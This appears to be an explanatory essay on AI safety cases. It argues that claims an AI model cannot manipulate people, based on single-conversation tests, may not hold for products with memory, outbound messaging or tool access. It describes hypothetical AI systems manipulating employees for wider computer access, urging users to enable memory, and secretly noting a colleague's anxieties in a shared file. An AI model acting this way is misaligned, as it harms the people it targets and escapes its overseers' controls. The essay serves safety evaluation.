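# How claims that an AI model cannot manipulate people depend on the way it is deployed

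## Safety cases, inability claims and manipulation

An AI developer that wants to release a model may argue that the model cannot manipulate people to a dangerous degree. Much of the evidence for such arguments comes from experiments in which volunteers talk with the model and then report whether their views have changed. Outside the laboratory, people use the model through products, and a developer can build very different products on the same model.

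Suppose a company sells the same trained language model as a chat window and as a personal assistant. The chat window keeps no memory between conversations. The assistant keeps notes about the user from month to month, can start conversations, and can read and send the user's email. Before launch, the company had volunteers each spend twenty minutes with the model while it tried to talk them into a poor financial decision, and hardly any of them agreed. This is fairly direct evidence about the chat window, since the test resembles that product. It is much weaker evidence about the assistant, which could record in March that a user is afraid of losing their job and bring up that fear in May, on the morning a worrying email arrives. The test did not include anything like this. Whether the test result can support releasing both products depends on exactly what the company claims.

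### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The objective is the claim to establish, for instance that the yearly probability of the system causing a disaster stays below a given figure. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, and the scope sets out the context, including who can use the system and how. Typically the developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to make a decision. Everyone involved starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so gaps in the argument count against the developer.

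In the example, the company's test is only evidence. To turn it into a safety case for the chat window, the company would have to explain why volunteers in an experiment respond as ordinary users would, and why a single conversation is the right length to test. The length is easy to justify if the product offers only single conversations. For the assistant, the company would need a different argument, and probably different evidence.

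Safety cases come from industries in which accidents can kill people. Britain formally introduced them in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in hazardous industries had traditionally shown that their plant was safe by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because the rules did little to make companies assess their own hazards thoroughly.

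One of those accidents destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the accident made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, that the operator should submit a safety case "in respect of each of its installations". Regulations made in 1992 put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into law, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a review by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The wording of the first recommendation is relevant to the two products because an operator with two platforms would have to submit two safety cases, even if both platforms used the same pumps from the same supplier.

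AI developers took up safety cases much later. Feakins and colleagues date the surge of interest to 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, made them a research programme. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks, the company policies for assessing and limiting risks from new models. Feakins and colleagues write from the older field of safety assurance, and they think AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case during design and update it until the system is retired. Research on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has concentrated on release and on showing that testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout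 development, not because none of them crashed in tests. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also treats the whole system as the thing to assure. A company that followed this tradition would have to update its safety case if it added memory to the chat window a year after launch.

There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues concede this and add that such evidence would be difficult to produce. Practitioners mostly consider the method effective, but critics argue that an adequate safety case is so hard to write and review that the exercise can create false assurance.

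### Inability arguments

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) classifies the arguments developers can make that an AI system is safe, and much of the later work builds on this classification. An inability claim is that a model could not cause a given harm even if it tried, and an inability argument is the reasoning that supports it. A control argument relies on safeguards, such as monitoring or restricted access, that would stop a capable model from causing the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, developers accept that the model could cause the harm but argue that it reliably behaves as intended.

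Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases for frontier AI to rest on inability, mainly because researchers know more about testing for dangerous capabilities than about proving that safeguards or good behaviour will hold. They do not expect this to last. Once a model has a dangerous capability, its developer needs a different argument.

Under Clymer and colleagues' sweeping definition of inability, the AI system must be incapable of causing the unacceptable outcome "in any realistic setting", even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. This fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a safety case, which holds for a stated context. Taken literally, a claim of inability in any realistic setting covers the chat window, the assistant and many products that nobody has built yet. The company could fall back on a narrower claim that the model cannot manipulate people to a dangerous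 degree as long as it retains nothing between conversations. That claim is easier to support, but it moves some way towards a control argument because it relies partly on a product restriction that the company can lift whenever it likes.

### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and coercion

Manipulation is influence that changes a person's beliefs or behaviour by bypassing or impairing their reasoning. Persuasion is a broader term for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour, including honest argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms in much this way and contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the philosopher Shlomo Cohen identifies rational persuasion, deception and coercion as the three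 concepts neighbouring manipulation.

A financial adviser could use rational persuasion, manipulation, deception or coercion. An adviser who lays out the fees and past returns of a pension fund is using rational persuasion. One who knows that the client is anxious, and dwells on poverty in old age until the client signs, is manipulating. An adviser who falsely says that the fund guarantees a return is deceiving the client. El-Sayed and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation that works by instilling a false belief. An adviser who threatens to freeze the client's existing savings is using coercion. The client may still be reasoning well, but the threat has removed every acceptable alternative. Real conversations tend to mix these forms. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body.

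Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups the main accounts into those that treat it as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The choice between them affects what a tester looks for. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, but nagging commonly counts as manipulation, which conflicts with an influential account on which manipulation is always hidden. Nagging also takes repetition. One explanation the encyclopedia discusses is that temptation can wear down a person's resistance until they form an intention that does not reflect their considered values. A product that can message the user every morning is well equipped to influence them in this way, and a tester who looks only for hidden influence within a single conversation will miss it. Testers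 can cover such cases by counting influence that impairs reasoning as well as influence that bypasses it.

Manipulation can be harmful in itself and in its results. El-Sayed and colleagues call damage to a person's autonomy or decision-making a process harm, and damage that follows from the changed belief or action an outcome harm. Either can occur without the other. Someone might use a guilt trip to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner, which interferes with the friend's reasoning but may still leave the friend better off. Conversely, El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who follows honest advice to eat more healthily and develops an eating disorder. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold that manipulation always involves process harm, but causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change goes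 against the target's own interests.

An inability claim about manipulation almost has to concern outcomes, because language models can write a guilt trip or a scare story. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model Akbulut and colleagues tested, produced manipulative behaviour when they prompted it to. A developer can hope to show that such attempts fail, or that their effects are never serious enough to matter. But success depends on the user as well as the text, and it may also depend on how often the user talks to the model and what the product has stored about them. These factors depend partly on the product.

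### Models, systems and deployment configurations

Anyone who claims that "the model" cannot manipulate people needs to specify what counts as part of the model, and this is not well settled. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, and many of the model definitions explained a model only by its relation to a system. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture (the structure of the network that uses them), and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface through which inputs and outputs pass.

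European law makes a similar distinction. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act states that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", and gives a user interface as an example of what they lack. The European Commission applies this distinction to AI agents, which can act through software tools as well as answer questions. It says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and will typically count as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

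A court in China convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model, after finding that components of the system had elicited the model's behaviour.

The deployment configuration is everything around the weights that determines what the model can retain, whom it can reach and what it can do. It includes memory, accounts, messaging, tools and any limits on use. When the company in the example switches on memory, it changes the configuration but not the weights. By the definitions of Sun and colleagues, it then has a different system but the same model. The company's test measured a system resembling the chat window, because the volunteers talked to the model through some interface, under some set of instructions and for some length of time. A claim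 about "the model" can therefore still seem to hold after the change, even though the test covered only the earlier system.

Four features of the configuration matter most for influence over weeks or months: cross-session memory, persistent accounts, outbound messaging and agent access.

A session is one continuous conversation. During a session, the model's input contains the earlier messages, so its replies can draw on what the user has already written. After the session ends, a model without memory retains nothing, because an ordinary conversation does not change its weights. A product with cross-session memory stores information about the user and adds it to the model's input in later sessions. El-Sayed and colleagues list the retention of user-specific information among the features that can make AI more persuasive, although they were referring to earlier prompts that still fit in the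 model's input. They see little harm in personalisation itself, since it also helps tailor honest advice to the person. But they think it makes manipulation more effective because, for example, someone prone to anxiety may be more easily swayed by fearmongering.

Stored information is of little use for manipulating a user unless the product can identify whose it is. A persistent account lets the product link a person's sessions, devices and history. Without one, the product cannot identify a returning user, so the model cannot deliberately build on any influence it had in earlier sessions.

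Outbound messaging lets the product contact a person who has not written first. In a chat window, the user decides when to talk and can end contact by not coming back. With outbound messaging, the assistant can choose when to make contact and can try again after a refusal.

Agent access is permission for the model to act through tools such as email, calendars, browsers or payments. It lets the model affect a person's circumstances and other people, as well as what the person reads. It may also blur the line between manipulation and coercion. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues described coercion by AI as largely hypothetical, but they were writing about systems that produce text. An assistant that controls a user's payments or calendar could directly restrict the user's options, which a model limited to chat cannot do.

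## Why a test result does not settle what a model can do in every product

The company's test result applies to one combination of model, product, people and time. Let S(w, c, p, t) be the probability that a model with weights w, running in deployment configuration c, harmfully manipulates a person drawn from population p within time t. In the test, c was a bare chat interface, p was the pool of volunteers and t was twenty minutes. When the company launches the assistant, w stays the same but c, p and t change.

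The formula leaves out who wants the manipulation to happen, because an inability claim is about whether an attempt would succeed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a machine-learning system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". S is how often the attempt would succeed, and the letters in brackets stand for the circumstances of the attempt.

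Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly divides risk into the deployment environment, the threat source (whoever or whatever might initiate the harm) and the enabling capability. The capability corresponds roughly to w, and the environment to c, p and t. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three categories and notes that a new environment can change a model's risk profile "even if its capabilities remain the same".

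To apply the scheme to persuasion, Shanghai AI Lab recruited 8,913 people to discuss nine topics with ten models. Each conversation lasted more than five turns, and participants rated their agreement with a position from 1 to 10 before and after it. This design suits comparisons between models because the weights vary while the environment stays much the same. It provides little evidence about how the company's model, whose weights are fixed, behaves across its different environments.

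### Three claims a developer might make

Suppose the company decides that S must stay below some threshold h. It could then make any of three claims:

- **The tested-configuration claim:** S stays below h in the product, population and period that the company tested.
- **The range claim:** S stays below h for every configuration, population and period in a stated range.
- **The unrestricted claim:** S stays below h in any realistic setting.

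The unrestricted claim implies the range claim, which implies the tested-configuration claim if the range includes the configuration the company tested. The reverse implications do not hold.

Suppose 1 per cent of the volunteers gave in. Everyone might be equally susceptible, with each conversation having an independent 1 per cent chance of success. An assistant that raised the subject every day for ninety days would then succeed with about 60 per cent of its users, because 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Alternatively, one person in a hundred might give in immediately and the rest never, so ninety conversations would succeed with no more people than one would. Real people are presumably somewhere in between, but a test that gives each volunteer a single conversation cannot show where. The 60 per cent figure also assumes that the model learns nothing about the user from earlier conversations.

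S counts success at any point within t, so it cannot fall as t gets longer if everything else stays the same. S over six months would then be at least as high as S over twenty minutes. Adding a feature such as a memory store should not make a determined attempt at manipulation less successful either, because the model can ignore the feature if it does not help. There are exceptions. For example, people may become warier of an assistant that writes to them unprompted. But a test of the simplest product is generally more likely to understate the risk from a product with more features than to overstate it.

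Clymer and colleagues define inability as an unrestricted claim. In their standard argument, testers look for ways the system could cause harm without any restrictions, for instance if someone published the weights. Buhl and colleagues make the inability claim within a safety case for a given operational context, so theirs is a range claim. That range can still be wide, because they expect the context will often be a general release, with many people using the system in open-ended ways. Their sketch of a safety case also includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, the software people build around a model.

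These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Clymer and colleagues also tie the safety case as a whole to a deployment setting and a fixed period. A problem arises when a developer claims "inability" in the broad sense but supports the claim with evidence from a single configuration.

### General and specific ability

Statements about what people can do have the same ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. An equally well-trained player miles from any court and without a racquet lacks that specific ability but still has the general ability to serve.

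In the chat window, the model is roughly like the player without a racquet. If manipulating someone over months requires notes about them, a model without notes lacks the specific ability to do it, even if it could use notes skilfully. But while the player's coach has seen her serve and knows she can, nobody has watched this model work with months of notes, so the company does not know whether it has the general ability to manipulate someone over that time.

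The encyclopedia also reports Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal constitution, and wide abilities, which depend on its surroundings as well. Intrinsic duplicates have the same narrow abilities. Two copies of the same weights are about as close to intrinsic duplicates as anything outside a thought experiment, so the copy in the chat window and the copy in the assistant share their narrow abilities. Harm to users depends on the wide ones. (The encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents, but nothing here turns on whether a language model is one.)

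Even a general ability depends on circumstances. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards while listening to music. One needs a particular song, one needs heavy metal, one needs classical music, and one can use any music. None of them can do it in silence, so a tester who examined them in a quiet room would report that nobody could memorise the pack. Kittle argues that people judge a general ability against a set of hypothetical circumstances, which is usually clear from context and left unstated. For a claim about a model, the developer has to specify those circumstances, for example by making a range claim.

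Kittle also discusses J. L. Austin's observation that "can" sometimes ascribes an ability, sometimes an opportunity and sometimes both. "Cannot" is ambiguous in the same way. The model may be unable to manipulate chat-window users over months because it lacks the skill or because the product gives it no opportunity. If it lacks the skill, it will lack it in any product that uses the same weights, whereas a different product could provide the opportunity.

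AI researchers use "capability" in different ways. Tse and colleagues use it to mean a model's core functional abilities. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses it to mean the actions an agent can carry out with its tools and resources, so an assistant that gains access to email gains a capability even though its weights have not changed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise describe the capabilities of frontier systems as depending on context, prompting and connected tools. A developer who reports that a model "lacks the capability" could be using the word in any of these senses.

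### The argument, premise by premise

The case against applying the company's result to the assistant can be set out in five steps:

1. To steer a person over weeks or months, a model needs to retain information, recognise the person, have repeated chances for contact and have some means of acting.
2. The product supplies much of this.
3. The test left it out.
4. A result obtained without these things puts no upper limit on success with them.
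5. So the result does not support an inability claim about a product that has them.

The opening premise overstates what a model needs to influence people. A model without memory would still have a lasting influence if it nudged every user towards the same investment in every conversation, because its weights would keep the nudges consistent. It doesn't need to message users, since a keen user will come back anyway. It doesn't need tools either, because a person it has won over can act on its behalf. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, describe how an AI system used inside a company might persuade employees to give it wider access to the company's computers.

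Memory and recognition let a system adapt to one person. In the slower scenario that Dassanayake and colleagues describe, the system earns trust through useful work and learns what motivates individual employees from its history with them. It could not do this if every conversation started afresh. A more defensible premise is that adapting to an individual over time requires retained information and recognition, and that chances for contact and access to tools make success more likely. This premise does not cover nudging every user in the same way, which a single-conversation test can detect in principle, although the effect of any one conversation may be too small to notice.

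The model needs some skill to use what the product supplies, because it must pick out what is worth recording and judge when to use it. But the facts themselves come from outside the weights. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about dangerous knowledge. Developers can limit what a model knows by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, but the model can still use such material if a search tool supplies it. A user's fear of losing their job in March also has to come from outside the weights, because it arose after the model was trained.

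The company's experiment left these things out, but the company could include them by running a longer experiment with memory switched on. The argument therefore shows that some evidence is too narrow to establish that a model cannot manipulate people, but it does not rule out that broader evidence could.

Most of the disagreement will probably be about the premise that the result sets no upper limit. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities that let an AI system affect the world. On its account, a system's capabilities have an absolute limit, and how close the system gets to it depends partly on its affordances. The company's test measured how far the model got with very few affordances. If people who resist for twenty minutes would also resist for six months, whatever the assistant knows about them, the limit is low and the model roughly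 reached it in the test. That is possible, but the company would have to show it in a safety case.

Testing the features one at a time would not be enough, because some capabilities arise only when two components are present together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) treats such capabilities formally. In the example, an assistant with memory but no outbound messaging has to wait for the user to write, while one with messaging but no memory can send only generic reminders. The message that mentions the user's fear on the morning of the worrying email requires memory, messaging and access to the inbox.

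The assistant may be safe, and a better test might show that it is, but the company does not have that evidence yet.

### Objections

A tester might be able to imitate memory without building it. Many models accept very long inputs, so the company could write three months of invented notes about a volunteer, paste them in where stored memories would go and see how the model uses them. An afternoon of this testing could answer questions about the model itself, such as whether it can connect a fear recorded in March with an email in May.

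Giving a model invented notes about a user reproduces the model's situation better than the person's. A volunteer who reads a message based on those notes has not spent three months confiding in the assistant, and has built up no trust or habit. The test also leaves out how the model would gather the information. In a real deployment, the model's earlier questions would determine what the user revealed, so a manipulative model could steer the conversation towards useful facts, and a test that supplies notes written by someone else does not measure whether it would succeed.

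Long inputs can also effectively give memory to a product described as having none, if a user can keep one conversation open for months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives longer context, meaning a larger maximum input, as an example of a change that can affect a model's risk profile. A claim about a product "without memory" therefore needs to include a limit on how long a session can last.

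Another reply to the argument relies on elicitation. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers devise proxy tasks rather than test every product. These are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not cause the real harm. Testers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of people doing the tasks, and check that it still fails. If it fails even then, the product around it might seem irrelevant.

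But elicitation changes the weights and the prompts. It changes the configuration only if testers also build the memory, accounts and messaging, in which case they have tested a richer product, in line with the argument's recommendation. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for a task. Fine-tuning is also harder for this kind of harm. An expert can write example answers to a biology quiz in a day, but it is difficult to think of an ethical way to collect demonstrations of one person manipulating another for six months. More generally, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as open questions how anyone could prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input, and how testers can tell a model that lacks a capability from one that has it but did not use it.

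Elicitation is much more convincing when it targets a capability that manipulation requires, which Tse and colleagues call a bottleneck capability. If a model cannot work out what a user is afraid of from a complete set of notes, a product that stores notes will not help it exploit that fear. Dassanayake and colleagues allow an inability argument of this kind when a model lacks situational awareness, strategic planning or theory of mind (the capacity to infer what other people think and want). Such an argument can cover many configurations at once, but the developer of a leading model would probably struggle to argue that it cannot plan.

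Some critics may think that claims about particular products are hardly worth making, because outsiders can add whatever the developer left out. For example, anyone who downloads a model's open weights can give it a memory store. These critics would say that only a claim that covers every deployment offers any protection.

Tse and colleagues propose that developers of open-weight models assess the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights, but accept that a hosted model can be assessed as its provider intends to run it. A company that publishes its weights no longer controls how the model is configured, so its claim about a range of configurations has to cover nearly everything that an unrestricted claim covers.

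A developer that offers a model through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to the model, keeps the weights and can cut off a customer. But customers keep any memory store on their own servers, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that providers have only a limited view of how people use their models downstream. The developer should assume that some customers will add memory, and any claim that covers the API should allow for it.

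A narrower claim about the chat window is still useful. Most people who use the chat window will never build anything around the model, so their exposure depends on what the company ships. If the unrestricted claim turns out to be false, the narrower one may also be the only true claim the company can make about what its model cannot do.

Some weak models stay weak whatever features a product gives them. Clymer and colleagues use the example of GPT-2, an early language model, which they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would not need a six-month trial to establish that GPT-2 is a poor manipulator, even with a notebook. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers demonstrate a margin of safety by testing a model on easier versions of the dangerous task, to show that it is far from managing the real one.

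A margin measured in a single conversation may not hold over repeated contact. Suppose the company's threshold is 20 per cent and its model succeeds in manipulating 1 per cent of people in one conversation. If the model made one independent attempt on each person every day, it would pass the threshold on the twenty-third day. The company would have better evidence of a margin if it tested the model with memory and repeated contact and the model still failed badly at manipulation.

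The argument about product features matters most for models of intermediate ability, because very weak models cannot use the features and very strong ones may not need them. A model that could ruin people in twenty minutes would fail the company's original test, whether or not the product gave it memory.

### Inability or safeguard?

The company's narrower claim is that its model cannot manipulate people as long as it retains nothing between conversations. It is hard to say whether this describes an inability of the model or a control placed on it.

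Clymer and colleagues explain the difference between inability and control with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant, the diamond is safe whatever the security, which illustrates inability. If the robber is in jail, the diamond is safe because of the jail, which illustrates control. The model in the chat window fits neither case very well. It may be much more capable than an infant, and it is limited because the company never built a memory feature, rather than by a restraint like the jail.

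*Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of a vase packed in bubblewrap, which is still fragile even though the wrapping keeps it from breaking. A developer can apply the same reasoning to a product limit by asking whether manipulation might succeed if the limit were removed and the model's weights stayed the same. If it might, the limit is a safeguard, even if the company, for example, left out memory to save money and never considered manipulation.

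This does not make every condition that prevents manipulation, such as a lack of electricity, a safeguard, because Clymer and colleagues' definition of inability covers only "realistic" circumstances. A model must be unable to manipulate people in all the circumstances it might plausibly end up in, and these plainly include a product with memory.

Both kinds of argument need tests in which the model fails, despite serious elicitation, under the conditions the claim covers. A control argument also needs evidence about the restriction. Clymer and colleagues require developers to show that the weights are secure, that the restrictions are in place, and that neither users nor the AI system can get around them. For the chat window, engineers would need to check that no data store carries information from one session to the next. The company would also need to say who can switch memory on, and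 what they must do first.

Users can weaken a restriction too. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances. For example, if users can turn on memory in a settings menu, a model could recommend that they do so, and it might give good reasons. A safeguard that depends on the user's choice therefore has to work even when the model has already influenced that user.

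Dassanayake and colleagues sort controls on manipulation into three groups. Detection means monitoring conversations for attempts, disruption means controlling how information passes between the system and people, and fortification means strengthening human and technical defences. Leaving out memory is closest to disruption. It has an advantage over monitoring, which can miss attempts, because it stays in force until somebody builds a memory store. But memory is useful, and the company has commercial reasons to build it.

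A safety case can reasonably combine an argument from inability with one from safeguards. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case rests mainly on inability, but the system it describes also includes an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. A company that combines the two arguments needs evidence for both. If it calls its whole argument "inability", it may never be asked who is allowed to turn memory on.

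### Two hard cases

Some users will supply the memory that a product lacks. For example, a user of the chat window might save each conversation and paste the old ones into every new session. The model would then receive months of personal history, from which it could tell that it is dealing with the same person as before, even though the company has not changed the product and it still retains nothing.

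Pasted history is probably less risky than built-in memory, because the user can see it, edit it and stop supplying it, and the model still has to wait for the user to begin. But a claim that the model is safe "with the memory feature off" covers users who paste in old chats, and the twenty-minute test did not include them. The company could have some volunteers bring transcripts of earlier conversations, or it could limit its claim to sessions that begin with no history. With the narrower claim, it would still need to consider how often people paste in old chats and whether the model encourages them to, for example by ending each session with a suggestion to save a summary for tomorrow, which would help recreate the memory that the company left out.

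In the second case, a workplace version of the assistant has no memory feature, but it can read and edit files in a team's shared folder. During one session, the model adds a line to a planning document noting that a colleague, Dana, is anxious about deadlines and tends to agree to things late on Fridays. It reads that line in a later session. No engineer designed a memory system, and each permission looks harmless by itself, but being able to read and write files that persist between sessions gives the model cross-session memory.

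This arrangement may be worse than an ordinary memory feature. Dana might have no account with the assistant and no settings page for deleting the note. The model could also read the note while talking to Dana's manager. If a reviewer asked whether the product had memory, the team that built it would honestly say no. A better question is whether anything the model writes in one session can reach it in another. The company could prevent this by making the folder read-only or clearing the model's edits after each session, but it would need to show that the safeguard worked.

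## What manipulation tests have measured, and under what conditions

The main published tests of AI manipulation resemble the company's twenty-minute experiment. The model exchanges messages with a person, or with a second model playing a person, and the testers check whether the target's views or behaviour change. The tests differ in who the target is, what counts as success and how hard the testers push the model to manipulate.

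### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines the level for manipulation as the ability to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", where extra harm on a severe scale could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

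Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, lists manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The main concern is therefore someone who deliberately uses a model to manipulate other people. The framework also ties its manipulation level to "direct human-AI interactions" (Google DeepMind, 2026), which seems to exclude a propagandist who hands out leaflets written by a model.

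### The Gemini 3 Pro test

To check Gemini 3 Pro against this level, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. The 421 people in the adversarial group discussed a topic with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the model to win people over to a particular position and had given it a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The 189 people in the control group instead read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after. The researchers also checked whether participants were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

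On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed people's views or behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. The two models did not differ significantly from each other. The results were well below Google DeepMind's alert threshold, which marks when a model might reach the critical level before its next assessment. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation. The model had not reached any of the framework's other critical levels either, so the company judged it acceptable to deploy.

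A comparison that finds no significant difference can still miss a fairly large one. Google DeepMind gives 421 and 189 as the group sizes "for each model", but these add up to the 610 people in the whole study, so it is unclear how many people talked to each model. Suppose 421 people talked to each, and 30 per cent of those who talked to the older model changed their minds. For the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, about 39 per cent would have to change their minds after talking to the newer model. If the 421 people were split equally between the models, that figure would rise to about 43 per cent.

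Finding that a new model is no more persuasive than the old one is also reassuring only if the old one was safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in public use, which provided some experience to draw on, but only with the products that contained it at the time.

The phrase "over the course of interactions" could refer to many people who each have one conversation with the model, which a test with one conversation per person matches reasonably well. It could also refer to one person who returns to the model repeatedly, and the test did not include anyone like that.

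The study appears to have run in a single sitting. Akbulut and colleagues, who describe the method in more detail, had participants give an opinion, talk to the model or read the cards, give their opinion again, complete the behavioural tasks and then read a debriefing. In the studies on public policy, participants could not leave the browser window, because the researchers had invented the charities and did not want anyone to look them up.

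The researchers had deceived people and tried to manipulate them, so they had good ethical reason to debrief them with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. But because they corrected any false impressions within the same session, they could not measure how long the effects would have lasted. To test influence over several weeks, researchers would have to leave people under the model's influence for that long before telling them the truth. Researchers have run multi-week studies of people using chatbots, but the Gemini 3 Pro result comes from the shorter design.

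### Nine studies in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues also used this method on a much larger scale, in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each person in the chat groups had at least five exchanges with the model.

The three subjects involved rather different decisions:

- **Public policy:** Participants gave their views on a national policy. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of, for example, £3 to a campaign group.
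- **Finance:** Participants divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could then stake a small real bonus on their choice.
- **Health:** Participants chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious. The model argued for one side in every conversation, under one of two sets of instructions. With explicit steering, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques to pursue a hidden goal. With non-explicit steering, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or make up facts. About a third of participants talked to the model under each set of instructions, and the remaining third read one-sided information cards.

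The model was most effective in finance, less effective in public policy and least effective in health. In one health comparison, people who already leaned towards the supplement the model promoted were less likely to become more convinced after talking to the non-explicitly steered model than after reading the cards. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result in one subject does not reliably predict the result in another.

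The model may not be the only cause of these differences. Akbulut and colleagues report success as an odds ratio, which is the odds that someone changed after talking to the model divided by the odds after reading the cards. The ratio falls when the cards are more persuasive, and the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other consumers. The model's built-in caution about health may also have made it less engaging, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject.

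An odds ratio also cannot show by itself whether a model stays below a limit on harm. Suppose the ratio is 2. If 5 per cent of people change their minds after reading the cards, about 10 per cent do so after talking to the model. If the figure for the cards is 20 per cent, the figure for the model is about 33 per cent. A company that had promised to keep manipulation below 20 per cent would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

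Results also varied by country. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. Results in the UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference in 9 of 14 comparisons. The direction of the difference also varied. In health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an opinion they already held but more likely to act, for instance by giving up part of their bonus.

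These differences bear on whether a result from one product applies to another. Akbulut and colleagues changed the population p and the subject of the conversation while keeping the model's weights and the basic chat format the same, and the results changed substantially. Adding months of memory or letting the model write first changes the interaction at least as much as switching from supplements to pensions, so it would be odd to assume without testing that results stay the same when a company does either.

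This argument only shifts the burden of proof. Akbulut and colleagues did not vary memory, accounts or outbound messaging, so their results cannot show that these features make manipulation more successful. They did vary the instructions to the model, and explicit steering was often no more successful than non-explicit steering. Some product changes may therefore have little effect on outcomes, but a developer has to test them to find out which.

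The outcome measure was also broader than manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds after hearing a good argument. If few people change their minds in the test, few can have done so because of manipulation. A high figure is harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that finance participants who talked to the model may simply have come to understand the funds better than those who read the cards.

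The stakes were low for a similar ethical reason. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so nobody could lose more than a small bonus. Their list of what they did not study includes highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, and settings such as companionship, romance and mental health. Those settings are particularly relevant to products with memory, because people often return to the same chatbot in them. Shanghai AI Lab's persuasion study also used single conversations, so it does not fill this gap.

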